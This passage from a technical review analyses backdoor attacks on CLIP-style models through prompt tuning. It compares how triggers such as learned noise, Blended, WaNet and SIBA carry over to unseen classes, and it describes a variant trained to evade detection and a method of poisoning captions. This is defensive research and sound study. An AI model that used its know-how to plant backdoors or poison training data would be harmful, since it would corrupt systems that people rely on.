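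Results on image-text retrieval, where the model ranks captions for an image, also suggest that the prompt is essential. Bai and colleagues adapted their attack to this task, and it succeeded on 98.3% of triggered images from Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. When Xiang and colleagues tested their reproduced model in ordinary retrieval, the attack succeeded in only 0.1% of cases. They attribute such failures to scoring methods that don't preserve the combination of prompt and trigger the attack depends on.

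They also report that the attack becomes fully effective again when another system reuses CLIP's image vectors for classification, which fits this account less well. Prompt tuning doesn't alter the image encoder, so only the noise could have this effect. Either the noise moves the image vectors further than Jindal and colleagues' plots suggest, or the reproduction differs from the original attack in some way. If the noise does move them that far, the text may contribute less than assumed above.

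The evidence that fixed prompts fail comes from a single baseline in one paper. Bai and colleagues report only its average ASR over 11 datasets, 2.21%, so it isn't clear whether the fixed prompt failed on all of them or had some success on one or two. The ASR on any one dataset can't have been above about 24%, and it could only have been that high if it was zero on the other ten.

The number of parameters is another possible explanation, since an image-conditioned prompt has 17 times as many as a fixed prompt of the same length. Zhou and colleagues ruled out size as the reason for CoCoOp's better clean accuracy, but Bai and colleagues don't report a similar control for the backdoor. A larger fixed prompt still could not change its text in response to a trigger, so it would probably also fail to carry the trigger to new classes, but testing this would take little compute.

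They also tested only one way of training a fixed prompt. A backdoor in a KgCoOp prompt might carry over better, because KgCoOp keeps the prompt close to a hand-written one, and its text vectors for new class names would be more like those for old names. The backdoor might also be weaker on the seen classes, since the attacker would have less freedom to adjust the prompt.

### Backdoors in other prompt methods

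The medical attacks show that a fixed prompt can carry a strong backdoor when the classes stay the same. Hanif and colleagues used four CLIP-style models trained on medical images and text, and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue samples. They tuned on 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of them. Their trigger combines learned noise, which changes pixel values by up to 8 out of 255, with a small visible patch in a corner. Khan and colleagues repeated the attack on 12 combinations of model and dataset. Excluding images of the target class, ASR ranged from 82.0% to 100% and was above 90% in all but one combination.

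The attack can work without the visible patch. On a nine-class dataset of colorectal tissue, Hanif and colleagues found attack success rates of 93.7% with the noise alone, 82.8% with the patch alone and 99.9% with both. The noise-only rate is close to the 95.31% that Bai and colleagues found for fixed prompts on seen classes.

Learning the noise seems to matter more with a fixed prompt than with an image-conditioned one. WaNet, a trigger that warps the image slightly in a preset pattern, reached between 18.5% and 59.9% with fixed prompts in the medical results that Khan and colleagues reproduce from the original study. With CoCoOp, Jindal and colleagues got an average of 92.52% on seen classes from the same type of trigger. The models and images differ too much for this comparison to prove much, but the gap is what one would expect if a meta-network can learn to respond to a preset trigger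 and a fixed prompt can only rearrange its text vectors around whatever shift the trigger causes.

Neither medical study held out any classes, so neither provides a second test of carry-over to new names. Khan and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer by moving a backdoored prompt and its noise, unchanged, from one medical model to another. On BioMedCLIP, the ASR of an attack trained on MedCLIP was less than ten points lower than that of an attack trained on BioMedCLIP directly. The gap was much larger in the opposite direction. A fixed-prompt backdoor can therefore sometimes survive a change of encoders. But the label list stayed the same, so the prompt was still used with the class names it was trained on.

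Other methods add trainable vectors on the image side. Raj and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, attacked detectors that find objects in a picture from a list of names. They inserted learned vectors into every layer of the image encoder, put an image-conditioned prompt modelled on CoCoOp in front of each class name, and trained both together with a small patch as the trigger. This was significantly more effective than using the image side or the text side alone, so an image-conditioned text prompt isn't enough for the strongest attack on a detector. The result may not apply to CLIP, because detectors such as Grounding DINO, their main test model, mix image and text features before producing an answer, and CLIP doesn't.

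*BadBone* (2026) describes an attack in which the backdoor is in the pre-trained model, and the victim later adds a learned visual prompt. The backdoor works only when the prompt and the trigger are both present, much as Xiang and colleagues found for prompt-tuning BadCLIP. But the attacker has to fine-tune the model itself, so the attack doesn't test what a prompt can carry on its own.

There appears to be no published ASR that separates seen from unseen classes for CLIP classifiers using MaPLe, visual prompts or adapters (small trainable layers added to a frozen model). The explanation above doesn't give a clear prediction for MaPLe. MaPLe learns vectors for both encoders, but these stay the same for every image, so the trigger can't change the text vectors. But the learned vectors in the image encoder could make the same faint noise shift the image vector much further. If that shift pointed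 towards the target's text vector, a MaPLe backdoor might carry over to new class names without an image-conditioned prompt.

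## Attack success on seen and unseen classes, by trigger type and dataset

How well a backdoor in a CoCoOp model carries over to unseen classes depends on the trigger and the dataset. Jindal and colleagues tested four triggers on ten datasets. The learned noise of prompt-tuning BadCLIP and a visible noise overlay both worked on more than 90% of unseen-class images in every dataset. A slight warp and a sparse, faint pattern worked less well, with success rates up to 44 percentage points lower on unseen classes than on seen ones.

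### What each trigger does to an image

The learned noise is the faint pattern used in prompt-tuning BadCLIP, which changes each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. In Jindal and colleagues' version, the average structural similarity (SSIM) between clean and triggered images is 0.96, the same as in the original attack.

Blended is the oldest of the four. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face-recognition systems and needed only about 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 for an ASR above 90%. To make a blended trigger, the attacker mixes each image $x$ with a fixed pattern $r$ in a fixed proportion $\alpha$:

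$$A(x)=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,r$$

Jindal and colleagues use random noise as the pattern. The largest changes to pixel values are at least 40 out of 255, ten times the limit for the learned noise, and the SSIM is only 0.51. This is the only one of the four triggers a person would easily notice.

SIBA, short for sparse and invisible backdoor attack, makes slight changes to a few pixels. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) build the pattern using a clean model. They compute how strongly each pixel affects the model's loss for the target class, keep the most influential pixels and set the rest of the pattern to zero. They then adjust the chosen pixels by gradient descent, within a limit of 8 out of 255, and choose the pixels again every five steps. The choice of pixels greatly affected the ASR, which on a set of face images was 96.21% for SIBA,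 27.79% when they optimized the values of randomly placed pixels, and 1.74% when the values were random too.

Jindal and colleagues allow SIBA's pattern to cover 1,600 pixels, the same number that Gao and colleagues used for faces. That is about 3% of CLIP's 224 by 224 pixel images, compared with almost 10% of the 128 by 128 pixel face images. The SSIM between the triggered image and the original is 0.9995, so the two are almost identical by this measure.

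*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker places a coarse grid of control points over the image, usually four by four, and gives each point a small random displacement. Smooth interpolation between the points then determines the source of each pixel's colour. The attacker uses the same warp for all images. During training, most images are clean, 10% have the attacker's warp and the target label, and another 20% have a randomly altered warp and their correct label. The altered warps teach the model to respond to the attacker's specific warp rather than to any distortion.

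Jindal and colleagues set the strength of their WaNet warp to 0.1, a fifth of the default, but it doesn't seem gentler than a warp at the default strength. Their warped images have an SSIM of 0.94, while Gao and colleagues used the default strength on faces and got 0.975, which is closer to the original image. The two groups may scale the warp differently, so the lower setting isn't good evidence that Jindal and colleagues' version is unusually weak.

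SSIM is also an imperfect guide to what people notice, because it penalises small shifts that the eye tends to miss. In Nguyen and Tran's test, human inspectors mistook 38.6% of warped images for genuine ones, but only 1.4% of blended images. Gao and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the SIBA image out of five, and the participants chose correctly 23% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

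### Average success rates

These are Jindal and colleagues' averages over ten datasets, along with the share of the seen-class ASR that each backdoor retains:

| Trigger | SSIM | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen | Transfer gap (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.51 | 99.73% | 97.65% | 2.08 | 97.9% |
| Learned noise (BadCLIP) | 0.96 | 99.04% | 96.70% | 2.34 | 97.6% |
| WaNet | 0.94 | 92.52% | 81.64% | 10.88 | 88.2% |
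| SIBA | 0.9995 | 66.30% | 52.18% | 14.12 | 78.7% |

The triggers that work best on seen classes also retain the most effectiveness on unseen ones. Among the three triggers from older attacks, the more visible ones are more successful. The learned noise is an exception, since it changes the image less than WaNet does, as measured by SSIM, but is nearly as effective as Blended. Its attacker can search for changes that this particular model responds to, whereas a WaNet attacker has to use a random warp that the meta-network may not be able to learn.

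Prompt-tuning BadCLIP applies its learned noise to every training image, while Jindal and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images for the three adapted attacks. Some of BadCLIP's lead over WaNet and SIBA may come from this extra training rather than from how the noise looks. Blended did at least as well with 10%, so the smaller amount is enough for a strong trigger.

### Results by dataset

The next table gives the ASR, in percent, on seen classes and then on unseen ones. The datasets are ordered roughly from fewest classes to most. The "original" column contains results from Bai and colleagues, and the other columns contain results from Jindal and colleagues.

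| Dataset | Learned noise, original | Learned noise, replication | Blended | WaNet | SIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 99.27 / 97.73 | 99.95 / 96.72 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 86.79 / 44.36 | 94.67 / 63.90 |
| OxfordPets | 98.70 / 99.23 | 98.09 / 94.01 | 99.83 / 92.47 | 81.99 / 64.39 | 48.04 / 42.55 |
| DTD | 98.93 / 96.93 | 94.20 / 90.16 | 98.91 / 95.72 | 80.07 / 75.12 | 82.49 / 71.99 |
| FGVCAircraft | 99.93 / 99.43 | 99.94 / 91.72 | 99.58 / 98.44 | 98.68 / 75.52 | 57.86 / 13.38 |
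| Caltech101 | 99.70 / 99.23 | 99.81 / 99.56 | 99.94 / 94.00 | 95.67 / 87.66 | 63.52 / 38.32 |
| Food101 | 99.07 / 98.73 | 99.71 / 98.48 | 99.93 / 99.82 | 96.83 / 95.20 | 78.09 / 73.80 |
| UCF101 | 99.77 / 99.47 | 99.63 / 98.99 | 99.95 / 99.26 | 94.04 / 89.30 | 94.14 / 82.31 |
| Flowers102 | 99.90 / 99.93 | 99.91 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 97.53 / 98.44 | 93.83 / 92.13 |
| StanfordCars | 99.80 / 99.80 | – | – | – | – |
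| SUN397 | 99.70 / 99.30 | 99.59 / 98.37 | 99.60 / 98.55 | 97.26 / 96.39 | 30.48 / 29.48 |
| ImageNet | 99.90 / 99.40 | 99.60 / 99.02 | 99.54 / 98.25 | 96.32 / 90.02 | 19.90 / 13.97 |

The average gaps for WaNet and SIBA mostly come from a few datasets. WaNet lost 42 points on EuroSAT, 23 on FGVCAircraft and 18 on OxfordPets, but an average of less than four on the other seven datasets. SIBA lost 44 points on FGVCAircraft, 31 on EuroSAT and 25 on Caltech101, and an average of about six on the rest.

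SIBA has the largest drop from seen to unseen classes in the table on FGVCAircraft, where the trigger worked on more than half of the images of seen aircraft but only about one in seven images of unseen aircraft. WaNet's 44.36% on EuroSAT is weaker than it looks, because guessing at random among the six names on that list would give 16.7%.

On Flowers102, no trigger lost as much as two points of attack success on unseen classes, and WaNet did slightly better on them than on seen ones. On Food101, SIBA lost the most, at 4.3 points. Carry-over was most consistent on SUN397, where the gap was about one point for each of the four triggers, even though SIBA worked on less than a third of the images.

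### The same loss can look large or small

Differences in percentage points can mislead when one trigger starts close to 100% and another starts near the middle. The size of the target's lead over the other names varies from image to image. Suppose these leads follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of images with a positive lead is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

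where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Working backwards from each ASR gives an estimate of the average lead, measured in standard deviations.

On FGVCAircraft, WaNet's lead falls from 2.2 on seen classes to 0.7 on unseen ones, a drop of 1.5. SIBA's falls from 0.2 to −1.1, a drop of 1.3. By this estimate, the two triggers lost about the same amount. The gap in attack success is still larger for SIBA (44 percentage points, against 23 for WaNet) because SIBA had almost no lead on seen classes, while WaNet had a large one.

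The two triggers also have similar drops on several other datasets, with both losing 1.3 on EuroSAT and 0.6 on Caltech101. On Flowers102, Food101 and SUN397, the lead changes by no more than 0.2 for either trigger. The triggers match less closely on OxfordPets, where WaNet lost 0.5 and SIBA 0.1. Still, the dataset seems to account for much of what a trigger loses on new names, while the choice of trigger determines how large a loss it can withstand.

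This calculation is rough because real leads may not follow a bell curve and each figure comes from a single trained model. It is also unreliable for the learned noise and Blended, because at 99.9% success a few test images can change the estimated lead a lot. Blended also doesn't fit the pattern well, since its attack success didn't fall on EuroSAT and fell most on OxfordPets and Caltech101.

### How strong the trigger is and how far it spreads

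Jindal and colleagues attribute SIBA's low ASR to the small number of pixels it changes, which gives the meta-network only a weak signal. This makes sense, because if the trigger shifts the frozen encoder's output less than the normal variation between images, clean and triggered images will be hard for the meta-network to distinguish.

The total amount of change supports this explanation. If every altered pixel changes by the maximum allowed, the squared changes add up to 1,600 × 8², or about 100,000, for SIBA and 50,176 × 4², or about 800,000, for the learned noise. By this measure, the noise can change the image about eight times as much while looking just as harmless.

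Gao and colleagues tested SIBA under easier conditions. They trained the whole network, so it could learn to detect the pattern, and they reached an ASR of about 96% with only 1% of the training images poisoned. But their trigger also covered three times as large a share of the image, and there were only 20 classes. A larger SIBA pattern worked better in their tests, and Jindal and colleagues expect the same in CLIP. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from freezing the encoder without a test that changes these conditions one at a time.

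SIBA's weak signal explains its low ASR, but not why the ASR falls on unseen classes. On ImageNet, the trigger already failed on four-fifths of the images from seen classes. On SUN397, the ASR was low for both seen and unseen classes, with almost no drop between them. A weak trigger can still carry over to new classes if it works on an equal share of their images.

Whether the trigger covers the whole image may also matter. CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder processes an image as 196 square patches. Learned noise, Blended and WaNet change nearly all of them. SIBA's pixels would fill only about six patches if packed together, and Gao and colleagues found that they tend to cluster where the target object's body would be, such as the fuselage and wings of an airplane. But WaNet still lost more than half of its chance-adjusted ASR on EuroSAT's unseen classes, so covering the whole image isn't enough to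 prevent a drop.

Comparing the four triggers also can't show whether sparseness or faintness matters, because the only sparse trigger is the faintest one. Testing a small, bright patch, which is sparse but not faint, in CoCoOp on the same datasets would show which property matters.

### Training the model to ignore similar triggers

WaNet's training data also differs from that of the other triggers in a way that could reduce its ASR. For every image with the attacker's warp and the target label, there are two with an altered warp and the correct label. The meta-network must therefore learn to respond to the attacker's warp but ignore similar ones, using only the frozen encoder's features.

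Jindal and colleagues built a variant of prompt-tuning BadCLIP to evade detection. They first trained the attack normally and fixed the learned noise. They then continued training with three kinds of images: clean ones, ones with the exact noise and the target label, and ones with a randomly altered version of the noise and their correct label. Average ASR fell to 64.07% on seen classes and 48.02% on unseen ones. The unseen-class ASR was therefore 75% of the seen-class ASR, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary attack.

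The trigger was still dense noise of the same strength, so neither visibility nor sparseness can explain the change. The largest drop was again on FGVCAircraft, from 93.04% to 35.03%. This suggests that a backdoor trained to respond very selectively gives the target class a smaller margin over the other classes, so it is more likely to fail when the class names change. WaNet's altered warps may have a similar effect, but testing this would require a comparison with a WaNet model trained without them.

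### Fine-grained classes

The classes in FGVCAircraft are aircraft variants that often look nearly the same and have names that combine letters and numbers. One might expect poor carry-over on such fine-grained datasets because the target's name is hard to separate from the unseen names, so a prompt that favours one aircraft could also favour others with similar names.

But Flowers102 and Food101 are also fine-grained, and their gaps are among the smallest. How well CLIP can distinguish the classes may explain the gaps better. On unseen classes, Jindal and colleagues' clean CoCoOp model classified only 32% of aircraft images and 48% of EuroSAT images correctly, compared with 74% for Flowers102 and 91% for Food101.

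This doesn't fit every dataset either. Accuracy on DTD's unseen classes is 50%, close to EuroSAT's, but WaNet lost only five points on DTD. On OxfordPets, WaNet lost 18 points even though the clean model gets 97% of unseen-class images right. The random warp used for OxfordPets may have been too gentle, since its SSIM of 0.959 was the highest of the ten, but ImageNet's warp was nearly as gentle, at 0.951, and still worked on 90% of unseen-class images.

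### The number of labels

A weak trigger should succeed less often when there are more class names, since any of them can score higher than the target. SIBA's results on seen classes partly fit this. Its attack success rate (ASR) was lowest on ImageNet and SUN397, which have the most classes, and highest on EuroSAT, which has the fewest. OxfordPets is an exception, since its ASR was only 48.04% with about 19 seen classes, while UCF101's was 94.14% with about 50.

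The seen and unseen halves of each dataset have nearly the same number of class names, so list length doesn't explain the gap in attack success between them. If anything, the largest drops are on datasets with few classes, probably because the number of names also affects training. On EuroSAT, the meta-network only had to learn a prompt that ranked the target above four other names. On SUN397, the prompt had to rank the target above nearly 200, and a prompt that can do this is more likely to rank it above names not used in training.

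The attacker also had very little to train on with EuroSAT. With 16 images for each of five classes and 10% of them poisoned, about eight images would have the trigger at a time, compared with about 800 for ImageNet's 500 seen classes.

The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though. Caltech101 and Flowers102 have about the same number, but SIBA lost 25 points on Caltech101 and less than two on Flowers102. Tuning on different numbers of classes from a single dataset, with the poisoned images held constant, would test the effect of class count without also changing the kind of picture.

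### The original and replicated results for learned noise

For prompt-tuning BadCLIP, the replication confirms that carry-over is high but finds a somewhat larger average gap, 2.34 points instead of half a point.

Nearly nine-tenths of the difference in unseen ASR between the original and the replication comes from FGVCAircraft, DTD and OxfordPets, on which the replication was five to eight points lower. On DTD, the attack was also weaker on seen classes, at 94.20% instead of 98.93%, so part of the shortfall there is unrelated to carry-over. The replication's lack of StanfordCars doesn't explain the difference, because without that dataset the original averages would still be 99.49% on seen classes and 98.94% on unseen ones.

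On the remaining seven datasets, the two groups' unseen rates differ by at most about one point. Such close agreement between separate groups is good evidence that the backdoor carries over to unseen classes of the same dataset.

### What happens to clean accuracy

The next table gives Jindal and colleagues' clean accuracy on unseen classes, with the averages for both halves at the bottom:

| Dataset | No backdoor | Learned noise | Blended | WaNet | SIBA |
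|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 47.54% | 47.85% | 49.33% | 43.49% | 44.31% |
| OxfordPets | 96.66% | 92.74% | 96.18% | 94.81% | 85.00% |
| DTD | 50.46% | 43.87% | 45.37% | 39.47% | 48.26% |
| FGVCAircraft | 31.97% | 31.37% | 28.13% | 31.07% | 32.99% |
| Caltech101 | 93.12% | 93.78% | 91.48% | 90.94% | 92.79% |
| Food101 | 90.93% | 90.89% | 86.48% | 88.91% | 89.90% |
| UCF101 | 73.62% | 69.49% | 65.57% | 68.91% | 72.72% |
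| Flowers102 | 73.62% | 72.20% | 71.13% | 70.21% | 73.05% |
| SUN397 | 75.54% | 76.86% | 71.21% | 71.62% | 70.26% |
| ImageNet | 69.39% | 69.72% | 65.90% | 66.38% | 66.51% |
| **Average, unseen** | 70.29% | 68.88% | 67.08% | 66.58% | 67.58% |
| **Average, seen** | 82.19% | 81.73% | 81.68% | 82.08% | 75.91% |

Blended and WaNet lower accuracy by about half a point or less on seen classes but by more than three points on unseen ones. A customer who tests the model only on the classes used for tuning would therefore miss most of the loss. Testing on unseen classes might not reveal it either, because ordinary CoCoOp also loses accuracy on them, and the customer would need a model tuned without a backdoor for comparison.

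SIBA is the only trigger that clearly lowered accuracy on seen classes, by more than six points on average. On DTD, accuracy fell from 75.60% to 61.47%. The likely reason is again SIBA's faint signal. If the meta-network can't distinguish triggered images from clean ones, the triggered images are simply mislabelled data, and training on them makes the model favour the target class even when there is no trigger. In that case, part of SIBA's ASR would come from this general preference rather than from the trigger.

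In Bai and colleagues' original attack, OxfordPets accounts for two-thirds of the total loss of clean accuracy on unseen classes compared with ordinary CoCoOp. Clean accuracy on unseen breeds fell from 97.69% to 84.03%, while on seen breeds it fell by little more than one percentage point.

The drop was smaller in the replication, where accuracy on unseen OxfordPets classes with the same kind of trigger was 92.74%, about four points below the clean model. The original figure is an average of three runs, so one bad run could explain it. For example, two runs at CoCoOp's usual level and one at 57% would give the same average. The drop on DTD looks more reliable, because accuracy on its unseen classes fell by more than six points in both studies.

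## What widens or narrows the gap between seen and unseen classes

Most changes to the set-up of prompt-tuning BadCLIP make little difference to how well its backdoor carries over. The trigger works on almost every image, even those from a different dataset, and the choice of image encoder hardly matters. Attack success falls noticeably when the attacker has very few training images or trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

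### Other datasets and other image styles

Bai and colleagues tuned a backdoored model on ImageNet and tested it on the ten other datasets without further training. The average ASR was 99.98%, with 100.0% on nine datasets and 99.77% on DTD. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 70.77%, about five points lower than when the model chose only among the seen half of the classes, so they probably tuned on all 1,000 classes.

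The ImageNet backdoor did better on other datasets than the same attack did within a single dataset. When tuned on half of a dataset's classes and tested on the other half, the attack averaged 98.98% ASR over the same ten datasets. The ImageNet backdoor even beat the backdoors tuned on each dataset's own classes. On EuroSAT, it reached 100.0%, while the EuroSAT backdoor reached 99.27% on the classes it was tuned on and 97.73% on the others. Shorter label lists can't explain this, since the ImageNet model chose among all of a dataset's classes instead of half.

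ImageNet's larger and more varied set of training classes is one possible cause, since the context has to rank the target above 999 other names, including animals, tools and food. But ImageNet also has 16,000 training images, compared with EuroSAT's 80, and Bai and colleagues didn't vary the number of images separately from the set of classes.

The target's name might matter too. ImageNet's first class in the usual order is the tench, a freshwater fish. A context that favours "tench" probably won't also favour the names of aircraft, whereas an aircraft target has a name much like those of its competitors. But this doesn't seem to be enough on its own. A tench is just as out of place among the mostly manufactured objects in the second half of ImageNet, where the backdoor tuned on the first half had an ASR of 99.40%.

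The trigger also works on images that CLIP fails to recognise. The ImageNet model classified only 23.40% of clean aircraft images and 45.13% of clean EuroSAT images correctly, but its ASR was 100.0% on both. WaNet lost the most on unseen classes in these two datasets, so CLIP's difficulty in telling their classes apart can't fully explain those losses. Poor recognition may help the attacker, because the correct name then has a smaller lead over the target name.

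Bai and colleagues also tested the ImageNet model on four datasets that keep ImageNet's class names but change the images:

| Test set | Kind of image | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 63.93% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | 48.47% | 99.70% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that classifiers often get wrong | 49.67% | 100.0% |
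| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 75.33% | 99.97% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 99.92%. Because the class names stay the same, this test isolates one of the two requirements for carry-over, that the meta-network still detects the noise on unfamiliar images. It did so even on drawings, which look very different from the training photographs.

An attack on models without a text encoder gives a similar result. In *Exposing Functional Fusion*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision transformer with an ordinary classification head. CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder is also a vision transformer. In their attack, a small network computes extra vectors from the image's features partway through the transformer and inserts them. They trained this network and a noise trigger on 100 ImageNet classes, then tested both on five other datasets, where ASR averaged 99.96%.

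Because there is no text to change, the attack has to work entirely through the image vector. The vectors of triggered images merged with those of the target class, whereas in prompt-tuning BadCLIP they remained separable by class. So image-conditioned vectors can carry a trigger to new kinds of images without changes to the text. The experiment is weaker evidence about new class names, because a classification head has a fixed list of outputs. A new dataset needs a new head, and it isn't clear what the target class then corresponds to.

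Liu and colleagues also tried vectors that stay the same for every image. On the classes used for training, these were just as effective as vectors that change with the image, with an average ASR of 99.90% compared with 99.92%, though clean accuracy was about five points lower. Fixed text prompts in CLIP also work well on seen classes but fail on new data. Liu and colleagues report no cross-dataset result for the fixed vectors, so it is unclear whether they fail in the same way.

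### The number of training images

Bai and colleagues varied the number of training images per class from one to sixteen on three datasets. They report only the harmonic mean of the attack success rates on seen and unseen classes. On Caltech101, that mean rose from 88.25% with one image per class to 99.46% with sixteen.

The harmonic mean doesn't reveal the gap, but it does limit how large the gap can be. Seen ASR can't exceed 100%, so unseen ASR $u$ must satisfy

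$$u\ \geq\ \frac{H}{2-H}$$

where $H$ is the harmonic mean, written as a fraction. With one image per class on Caltech101, unseen ASR was therefore at least 79%. The gap could have been as large as 21 points, or there could have been no gap at all, with both rates at 88.25%. With sixteen images per class, unseen ASR was at least 98.9%.

StanfordCars seems to need less data than Caltech101, since its harmonic mean was already 98.01% with one image per class. But StanfordCars has 196 classes, about twice as many as the other two datasets, so one image per class gives the attacker twice as many images. The next table arranges the same results by the approximate total number of training images:

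| Training images in total | Caltech101 | UCF101 | StanfordCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.25% | 94.77% | – |
| 100 | 96.42% | 97.88% | 98.01% |
| 200 | 98.76% | 98.66% | 98.90% |
| 400 | 98.97% | 99.40% | 98.83% |
| 800 | 99.46% | 99.62% | 99.63% |
| 1,600 | – | – | 99.80% |

When compared by total number of images, results on the three datasets are nearly the same from 200 images upwards. The total therefore seems to matter more than the number per class, which would help explain why a backdoor tuned on ImageNet works so well on other datasets. But the total doesn't explain everything, since the harmonic mean was higher on EuroSAT with 80 images (98.49%) than on DTD with nearly 400 (97.92%).

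More images also mean more training steps if the number of epochs stays the same, so an attacker with 50 images might do better just by training longer. Bai and colleagues don't report trying this.

Customers would also have little reason to use a model that an attacker had tuned on one image per class. On all three datasets, its clean accuracy was lower than that of untuned CLIP with hand-written prompts. On Caltech101, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy was 91.05%, compared with 95.40% for untuned CLIP.

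### Noise strength, encoder, context length and warm-up

Bai and colleagues tested five limits on the noise, from 0.1 to 4. They don't give the unit, but Jindal and colleagues, who followed their set-up, write the default limit as 4/255. A limit of 1 therefore lets each pixel value change by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. ASR and clean accuracy both rose as the limit increased to 1, then changed little. Liu and colleagues found the same levelling-off in their attack on vision transformers.

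One step is also the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, so weaker noise would disappear when the attacker saved the picture. The attack therefore works at nearly full strength with the faintest noise that can be saved.

This result complicates the explanation that SIBA is weak because its total change to the image is too small for the meta-network to detect. At a limit of 1, the squared changes of the learned noise add up to at most about 50,000, half of SIBA's maximum. Yet the learned noise works about as well as it does at full strength, while SIBA averaged only 52% on unseen classes. The meta-network can evidently detect a very small change when the attacker trains the noise and the meta-network together.

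The type of image encoder made almost no difference. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network that, unlike ViT-B/16, doesn't divide the image into patches, the harmonic means were 99.46% on Caltech101, 99.83% on StanfordCars and 99.71% on UCF101. All three are within 0.1 points of the ViT-B/16 results, although clean accuracy was lower on each dataset. The attack also worked on two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP with different pre-training data. On UCF101, ASR was 98.81% for a version with a pre-trained language model as its text encoder and 99.90% for a much larger version. Bai and colleagues report only one figure for each version, so these results don't show whether the gap changed.

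Context length mattered just as little. With four, eight or sixteen context vectors, the harmonic mean stayed above 99% on the same three datasets, and no length was best on all of them. The attack evidently works without the extra capacity of a longer prompt.

The warm-up, in which the attacker trains the noise alone, is the only one of these settings for which Bai and colleagues report seen and unseen ASR separately:

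| | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen | Transfer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up | 99.64% | 98.43% | 1.21 |
| With warm-up | 99.52% | 99.02% | 0.50 |

The warm-up reduced the gap by more than half, almost entirely by raising ASR on unseen classes. Perhaps noise that works with a randomly weighted meta-network depends less on the seen class names than noise trained alongside the meta-network from the start. But the difference is 0.7 points, and two groups' results for the same attack have differed by more than that, so the effect may not be real. The warm-up improved clean accuracy more, by about two points on unseen classes.

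### A backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger

Jindal and colleagues trained a variant of prompt-tuning BadCLIP to ignore close copies of its trigger. The variant's average gap between seen and unseen classes was 16 points, compared with 2.34 for the ordinary attack. Making the backdoor more selective mainly reduced attack success, while clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of the ordinary attack's on both seen and unseen classes. Their detector still caught the variant on most datasets.

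The losses were very uneven:

| Dataset | ASR, seen | ASR, unseen | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 69.33% | 65.39% | 94% |
| UCF101 | 65.80% | 61.18% | 93% |
| Caltech101 | 64.11% | 58.95% | 92% |
| DTD | 63.04% | 56.25% | 89% |
| SUN397 | 67.73% | 60.32% | 89% |
| Food101 | 56.35% | 48.38% | 86% |
| ImageNet | 71.68% | 52.93% | 74% |
| OxfordPets | 37.26% | 21.57% | 58% |
| EuroSAT | 52.38% | 20.18% | 39% |
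| FGVCAircraft | 93.04% | 35.03% | 38% |

WaNet also lost the most on the three datasets at the bottom, which is more evidence that some datasets make carry-over harder regardless of the trigger.

The variant with a narrower response to the trigger carried over less well to unseen classes, probably because the target's lead was smaller to begin with. By the bell-curve estimate, the new class names reduced that lead by about the same amount for this variant and the ordinary attack, roughly 1.9 standard deviations on FGVCAircraft and 0.5 on OxfordPets. The estimate is rough, especially for an ASR close to 100%.

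### Image-text retrieval and object detection

Retrieval is a demanding test of carry-over to new text because the model chooses among whole captions that weren't used for tuning. Bai and colleagues reached a 98.3% success rate on Flickr30K after tuning on only 3% of its training data. On clean images, their model ranked a correct caption first 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% for ordinary CoCoOp. The gap between seen and unseen captions can't be calculated because there is no matching figure for captions used in tuning. Xiang and colleagues' reproduced model also almost never succeeded at retrieval.

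Raj and Arora attacked open-vocabulary detectors, which accept any list of category names, but they tuned and tested on the same categories, between two and seven per dataset. Their results therefore don't show whether a detector's backdoor carries over to new categories.

Raj and Arora tested the effect of changing the target's own name, which nobody seems to have done in CLIP classifiers. On a dataset of vehicles, their trigger made Grounding DINO label 79% of other vehicles as "Bus". Changing that label to "Buses" reduced the attack success rate to 71%, "Omnibus" to 49%, and "A Bus" to 4%. They suggest that the backdoor was overfitted to the exact word and that training on several versions of the name would probably reduce the overfitting.

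The trigger still disrupted the detector after the name change. With "A Bus" on the list, mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and labels objects, fell from 62.9 on clean images to 29.4 on triggered ones. But the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label the detector gave. Gu and colleagues found much the same when they retrained their sign classifier on Swedish signs.

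Image-conditioned text prompts also mattered less in this attack than in CLIP. Removing the meta-network reduced ASR only from 79% to 73%. That fits the CLIP results, where fixed prompts fail only when the class names are new. Testing a detector on held-out categories, with and without the meta-network, would show whether the same is true of detection.

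## Backdoors planted by fine-tuning the encoders

An attacker who fine-tunes CLIP's encoders on poisoned image-caption pairs can plant a backdoor that works on nearly every ImageNet image, even though the tuning data has no ImageNet labels. This is good evidence that encoder-level backdoors carry over to new class names, but it isn't conclusive, because the studies didn't exclude any classes from the tuning data.

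### How a poisoned caption changes the image encoder

The attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary photograph, say of a beach, and replaces its caption with "a photo of a banana". During fine-tuning, CLIP compares the image with every caption in the batch. Let $v$ be the image's feature vector, $t_1$ to $t_N$ the vectors of the captions, and $t_*$ the vector of the banana caption. The image's share of the contrastive loss is

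$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot t_*/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

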